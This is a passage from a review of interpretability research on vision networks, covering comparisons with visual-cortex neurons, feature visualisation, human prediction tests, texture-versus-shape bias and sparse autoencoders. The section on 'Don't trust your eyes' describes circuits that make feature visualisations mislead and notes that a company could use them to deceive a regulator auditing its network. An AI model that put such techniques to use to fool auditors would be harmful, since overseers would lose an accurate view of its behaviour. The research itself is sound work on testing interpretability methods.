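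A network unit can predict a neuron's response even when the two respond to different properties. Suppose a neuron responds only to contrast, and a network unit responds only to fur. If contrast and fur have a correlation of 0.7 across the test photographs, the unit accounts for 49% of the variance in the neuron's response. Bowers and colleagues argued that controlled experiments, in which researchers manipulate one property to test a specific hypothesis, should carry more weight. They added that deep networks fail to reproduce many findings from such experiments on human vision.

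Several groups replied in the same journal. James DiCarlo and colleagues defended shared tests on large image sets because they make models produce a number for every image, so researchers can compare models and reject the worse ones. Researchers can also add results from controlled experiments to these tests. Tal Golan and colleagues argued that deep networks are a language for stating hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis, so the failures of today's classifiers do not count against every possible network.

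Both replies are reasonable, but neither removes the confounds in existing scores. In Leutenegger's comparison, for instance, brightness and contrast alone predicted V1 voxels better than the networks did. A low score can rule out a model more safely than a high score can confirm its mechanism. In Cadena and colleagues' V1 results, for example, VGG-19 and a three-layer network trained on recordings scored within two percentage points of each other despite having very different structures.

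A model is less likely to predict responses correctly by accident when researchers show the animal images designed with that model, as Ding and colleagues did. A model that relied on a property merely correlated in photographs with the one the neurons respond to would probably fail this test, because the optimised images need not preserve that correlation.

Another approach is to check properties that the score does not measure. In *Beyond Single Neurons*, Liscai, Luconi and colleagues (2025) trained a digital twin on recordings of more than 75,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex. Its median noise-normalised correlation ranged from 0.47 to 0.58 across recording sessions, similar to that of the only comparable model. They then checked whether the responses of the simulated V1 neurons, taken together, varied across images as those of real neurons do.

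Principal component analysis orders the components of the population's activity by decreasing variance. In mouse V1, the variance of the nth component falls approximately as n^(−α), with an α of 1.04 for natural images. In the twin, α was 0.82, so the hundredth component had about 2.3% of the variance of the first, compared with 0.8% in the mouse. When the later components have too much variance, a slight change to an image can alter the population's response abruptly. According to the theory that Liscai and colleagues used, an α below 1 implies that the responses do not change continuously with the image.

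A simple classifier could identify objects more easily from activity in some visual areas than in others, and the twin did not reproduce these differences either. Training methods that encouraged robustness brought the twin's population responses closer to those measured in experiments. So a model can predict individual neurons fairly well and still misrepresent their activity as a population.

### Feedback, learning and wiring

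Even a network with a perfect prediction score would differ from V1 in known ways. In a standard classifier, activity passes in one direction from the image to the label, whereas V1 neurons also receive signals from their neighbours and from later visual areas. Cadena and colleagues said future models should include these lateral and feedback connections. A feedforward network can imitate some of their effects, much as Rowekamp and Sharpee used squared filters to stand in for local interactions. But a network that predicts the total number of impulses in a 60-millisecond window may not reproduce how the response develops during that time.

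The networks also learn differently from animals. A classifier trained on ImageNet receives a correct label for each of over a million photographs, far more labels than an animal receives. Networks trained without labels can also predict responses in mouse cortex, which makes this difference less of an obstacle but does not identify the learning rule that the brain uses. Data-driven models are even less informative about how the brain learns, because researchers fit them to an adult animal's responses.

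A network unit can excite some units and inhibit others, whereas most cortical neurons do only one or the other. Convolution also applies the same filters at every position, but no known mechanism in the cortex copies connection strengths from one place to another. Celeghin and colleagues point out that visual signals leave the retina in several parallel channels, carried by ganglion cells with different specialities, while a standard network starts with a single image. They also describe a network in which pooling over neighbouring positions produced units like complex cells, and pooling over features arranged the units into an orderly map of orientations. Some mammals have such maps in V1 and others do not, so two animals with similar complex cells could differ in how those cells are laid out and connected.

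## Tests of whether these explanations are reliable

Most explanations of network units depend on researchers judging what a unit detects from images and weights. Those judgements can be wrong, so researchers need tests that a wrong explanation would fail. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues made three general claims about neural networks, which they called deliberately speculative, and compared them with three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but his third, about how cells form, was wrong.

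### Three claims and how they could fail

The claim about features is that networks consist of features people can understand, and that each feature corresponds to a single unit or a weighted combination of units in one layer. The claim would be doubtful if most of the combinations that affect a network's output matched no property a person could describe, or if people who had seen the explanation still could not predict responses to new images. A polysemantic unit does not refute the claim, because the features could be combinations of units. But allowing combinations makes the claim harder to test, because there are so many that some will look meaningful by chance.

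Under the circuits claim, the weights connecting these features form algorithms that people can also understand. Olah and colleagues proposed testing this by editing a circuit's weights. Researchers who understand the circuit should be able to predict what will change, and repeated failures would count against the claim. The hand-written curve detectors show that the proposed steps can detect curves, but they don't show that editing InceptionV1's own weights would have the predicted effects.

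The third claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. Finding accurate classifiers that have no curve features, or that build them in quite different ways, would count against it. Correlated responses are only weak support, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same photographs. Olah and colleagues thought the strongest evidence would be a feature that researchers found first in networks and later in animals. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. The mouse neurons come close to being such a case, though nobody has tested them and the network units in the same experiment.

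### Feature visualisations that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose feature visualisations have nothing to do with how their units respond to photographs. They started with InceptionV1's final layer, where each unit stands for one category. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The researchers added a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. They then connected these to three new units, which work roughly as follows:

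B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

The constant k is large enough to push B or C below zero, so only one of them can be active at a time. With k = 100 and some invented responses, the circuit gives:

| Input | D | F | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of feathers | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Synthetic image | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

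When the input is a photograph, A has the same activation as the feather unit. Feature visualisation starts from noise and never produces an image that E classifies as a photograph, so it can increase A's activation only by increasing D's. The resulting image shows a doughnut, even though A does not respond to doughnuts in photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues used copies of this circuit to swap the visualisations of all the units in the final layer. InceptionV1's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E classified 99.49% of inputs correctly. A slightly modified version of the circuit made the visualisations show the Mona Lisa.

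A second method needs no classifier, because visualisations usually excite a unit far more than any photograph does. The researchers added a filter with a bias so negative that it activates only at these extreme levels and not for photographs. In one layer of ResNet-50, this made the visualisations of all 512 units nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

These constructions matter most for auditing. A company that wanted to hide what its network does could, in principle, give a regulator a network with misleading visualisations. The constructions are weaker evidence about ordinary networks, because ordinary training does not obviously reward telling photographs from synthetic images. They still show that a convincing visualisation does not prove what a unit does with photographs.

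### A test on an unmodified network

Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They made a visualisation for each category, such as "cat", and compared the activity it caused in each layer with the activity caused by photographs of that category. On their scale, 1 means that the visualisation is as similar to the photographs as they are to one another, and 0 means that it is no more similar to them than photographs of another category are. The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

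Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. Their experiment does not establish this for edge and curve units, because it tested only visualisations of units in the final layer. A synthetic image of a cat can have strange colours and textures and still contain the parts that the last layers need. They accept that differences in simple features would be harmless, but they expected a closer match in the middle layers, which respond to object parts. A visualisation of a curve unit need not resemble a whole photograph, so testing it would require a different comparison, such as with small patches that contain curves.

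They also proved that the images that excite a unit most and least, together with the size of those two responses, are usually not enough to predict its other responses. Two linear filters that each receive two pixels, x and y, with values between 0 and 1, illustrate the problem:

f(x, y) = (2x − y + 1)/3

g(x, y) = (x − 2y + 2)/3

Both filters give their highest response, 1, when x = 1 and y = 0, and their lowest, 0, when x = 0 and y = 1. But when both pixels are white, f gives 0.67 and g gives 0.33. Someone who had seen only the two extreme images could not tell whether a filter's response to a white patch would be closer to its maximum or its minimum.

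The proof concerns what visualisations can guarantee, not how often they mislead. Researchers can also use information that the proof leaves out. In a network's first layer, they can read the weights, which immediately distinguish f from g. For the curve units, they used photographs, drawings and weights as well as visualisations. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always alongside other methods. Olah and colleagues had given similar advice. Example photographs are not completely reliable either, because other researchers have found ways to manipulate them.

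### Predicting a unit's response

If an explanation is good, people who have seen it should be better at predicting what a unit will do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation in this way:

usefulness = P(correct with explanation) − P(correct without explanation)

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could use example images to predict the responses of units in InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that excited it least, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. They were right 82% of the time with feature visualisations and 92% with photographs. Without examples, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected by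 chance. Participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers almost four seconds faster.

In these experiments, units that researchers had picked as easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. People with experience of convolutional networks did no better than people without it. Both experiments were small, with 10 participants in one and 23 in the other.

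The photographs have an advantage in this task because participants had to predict responses to other photographs. Borowski and colleagues consider this fair, since researchers mainly want to know how a network processes natural images. But supporters of feature visualisation value it for showing what causes a response, not just what accompanies it. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) describes a test of this causal claim, in which 323 online participants predicted how covering part of an image would change a unit's response. Visualisations helped, but no more than photographs that strongly excited the unit.

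The 92% figure also comes from an unusually easy task. One photograph was among those that excited the unit most and the other among those that excited it least, and the experiment was designed to measure the best performance people could reach. Participants' correct answers often surprised Borowski and colleagues, who could not explain how the participants had reached them.

### Larger networks and harder questions

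Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the test on 767 units from nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. There was reason to expect larger networks to be easier to interpret, because with more units, fewer features have to share each one.

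The researchers found that networks that classified images more accurately, or made more human-like mistakes, were no easier to interpret. With photographs as examples, people scored around 80% for all nine networks, and they scored slightly lower for the ConvNeXt and the vision transformer than for InceptionV1.

For two of the networks, the researchers then made the task harder by choosing less extreme photographs. Even in the first step, when the photograph that excited the unit more still came from the 99th percentile of its responses, performance dropped sharply with example photographs and fell almost to chance with visualisations. People can therefore learn from extreme examples what excites a unit most without learning how it usually behaves. Similarly, curves clearly explain the strong responses of InceptionV1's curve unit 379 but not all its weak ones.

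Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that this kind of test is flawed because participants can beat chance by elimination. The researchers replaced the most exciting example photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what the unit detects. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but participants were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. Participants could still use the least exciting images to rule out an answer. If those images all show maize, for example, the right answer is probably the photograph without maize.

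In the 2023 study, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer, but the gains over the new baselines are 23 and about 27 points, which reverses the order. Subtracting the baselines is only a rough correction, because people who recognise a feature may not need to eliminate anything. Still, it shows that differences of a few points between networks in the older studies mean little. This flaw is much less likely to explain the sharp drop on harder questions.

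### Texture against shape

A network with edge and curve detectors does not necessarily recognise objects by their shape. Fur and woven cloth also contain many short edges, so the network could use its edge detectors mainly to identify textures. To use shape as people do, it would have to combine edges across much of the object.

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether classifiers rely on outline or texture. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the textures of another, to make cue-conflict images, in which the outline of one object has the texture of a different one. People mostly identified these images by outline. When shown a cat with the skin of an elephant, ResNet-50 assigned 63.9% probability to "Indian elephant", 26.4% to "indri" (a lemur) and 9.6% to "black swan", leaving about 0.1% for all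 other categories combined, including every type of cat.

The usual measure, called shape bias, counts only the images where the network chose one of the two intended categories:

shape bias = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture))

A standard ResNet-50 classifies such images by texture in 70 to 80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues trained the same architecture on photographs with altered textures, and it learned to rely on shape instead. The reliance on texture therefore depends on the training images and is not an unavoidable result of convolution.

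Later researchers have questioned whether cue-conflict images measure texture preference at all. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture taken from the second object often includes pieces of that object's outline. The texture also fills the background, so it covers more of the image than the shape does. The human participants had answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's silhouette, which could have drawn their attention to shape. *Visual Anagrams* reports that removing the texture from the background changes the scores considerably, even though the object's shape stays the same.

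Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away fine texture, or cut the image into squares and shuffled them. Shuffling nine large squares disrupts an object's overall shape, while shuffling 36 small ones also breaks up its local contours. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy without fine texture and 83% after the nine-square shuffle, but only 28% after the 36-square shuffle. People kept 76% after the 36-square shuffle. With modern training methods, ResNet-50 kept 62%, and ConvNeXt V2 kept 65%.

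These results suggest that the older network depended heavily on contours larger than one small square (about 37 pixels wide), but not on the arrangement of the whole object. That would fit a network that uses edges and curves but does not use shape the way people do. However, shuffling also adds false edges where the squares meet, and a network might be more sensitive to these than people are. In addition, at almost the same setting, the smoothing filter left about half the texture by the researchers' measure, so the 80% does not show how the network would do without texture.

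In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) identified another problem, this one with the shape-bias formula. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score, 0.8, as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The old cue-conflict images were also hard to recognise. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose from all thousand ImageNet categories, they identified the intended shape in only 4% of the images and the intended texture in 21%.

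Kim and colleagues made 6,000 clearer images in 20 categories, half with a distinctive shape and half with a distinctive texture. They scored each cue separately by the reciprocal of the correct category's rank in the network's output, so second place earns 1/2. ResNet-50 showed almost no preference on these images, with 0.49 for texture compared with 0.77 on the old set. Newer networks, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DINOv2, consistently preferred shape. Among networks with the same architecture, the more accurate ones tended to use both cues better.

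The new test presents each cue in as pure a form as possible, so it is better at measuring how well a network can use shape and texture than which one the network follows when they conflict. The 2018 claim of a strong texture bias no longer holds as a general description of image classifiers, but the newer results do not show that networks combine contours into whole shapes as people do. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports progress towards human-like shape use from training that imitates the development of human vision. However, it uses the older measure of shape bias, so the problems with cue-conflict images also apply to its results.

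### From edges to deeper layers

Experimenters can draw curves at any angle and radius, but they can't describe every dog's head with a short list of numbers. Olah and colleagues suggest rendering dog heads at different angles from three-dimensional models, which covers pose but not all the differences in breed, coat and lighting. Deeper units also depend on a longer series of earlier steps, and researchers may have misunderstood any of them.

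The prediction experiments do not show that units generally become harder to interpret in deeper layers. Borowski and colleagues found that people scored well in most layers of InceptionV1. Zimmermann and colleagues tested nine networks, and in most of them a layer's depth hardly predicted how well people did. The exceptions were the two networks trained to match pictures with captions, whose later layers were easier to interpret than their early ones. These results do not show that people understand a deep unit as thoroughly as an edge filter, because they mostly concern extreme responses and Zimmermann and colleagues left out the very first layers, where researchers can read the filters directly.

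The weights in InceptionV1's dog-head circuit give researchers something to test. The units for left-facing and right-facing heads inhibit each other over several layers before a later unit combines them. A unit for a head with a neck responds only when the head is on the correct side. Olah and colleagues pointed out that the network could have simply detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snouts instead. They planned to test their explanation by editing the weights. Until someone does this, their explanation has weaker support than the one for the curve circuit, which researchers have at least rebuilt by hand.

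Sparse autoencoders can help researchers study deep layers where single units mix several features. Colin and colleagues trained them on the last layers of six vision transformers and tested the features on 377 people. Participants saw a visualisation of a feature, nine example photographs and maps of where the feature was active. They then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected it to be active. A score of 50 corresponds to chance, and 100 to a click on the most active point.

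| Network | Training | Location score | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71.0 | 3.68 |

All the scores are well above chance, so people can learn something about features in the last layer. But the networks trained without category labels scored lower than the network of the same size trained with them. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest location score. Feeling that you understand a feature is therefore poor evidence that you do, even for researchers who label features by eye.

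Colin and colleagues conclude that a network's ability and its interpretability are largely independent, because they found no significant correlation between the two. With only six networks, the experiment could easily have missed a correlation. Interpretability correlated negatively with accuracy in both classifying images and outlining objects, with coefficients between −0.48 and −0.77. Networks with more localised features had higher interpretability scores, which was the clearest pattern. Zimmermann and colleagues had found no similar relationship among individual units, so it may hold between networks, or for autoencoder features, but not for every kind of unit.

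Testing people is also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that covering all of InceptionV1's units, about 7,000 by their count, would cost around $25,000. Automated methods are cheaper. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes one that converts a feature's example images into a representation of their meaning, then calculates how clearly they share a theme and whether they contain several unrelated ones. The researchers compared these measures with people's judgements. Such scores can help find polysemantic units, but like the human tests, they depend on which examples researchers choose. If researchers use only the images that produce the strongest responses, the scores will miss the same weak responses that people fail to predict.

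None of these methods shows whether the network needs the feature. To test that, researchers have to remove the feature, which is called ablation. In the 2025 study of three transformers, removing features from random circuits had about two thirds of the effect of removing them from the selected circuits, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the network, whichever features are removed. Ablation could also show that the features that are easiest to understand are not the most important. Borowski and colleagues cite a 2018 suggestion by Ari Morcos and others that easily understood units may matter less to a network than confusing ones.

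Olah and colleagues have a partial answer to the critics. They acknowledged from the start that some units lack a simple meaning, and described these polysemantic units as a major challenge. They argue that small circuits allow rigorous tests because researchers can calculate exactly what a few weights do. Each result covers only a tiny part of the network, but they hoped that researchers could eventually explain a whole network's behaviour by combining many such results. The tests so far support that approach best for edges and curves. For deeper layers, a more demanding test would be whether an explanation helps people find and repair a network's mistakes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists this as a separate measure, and the prediction experiments with visualisations and example photographs did not measure it.
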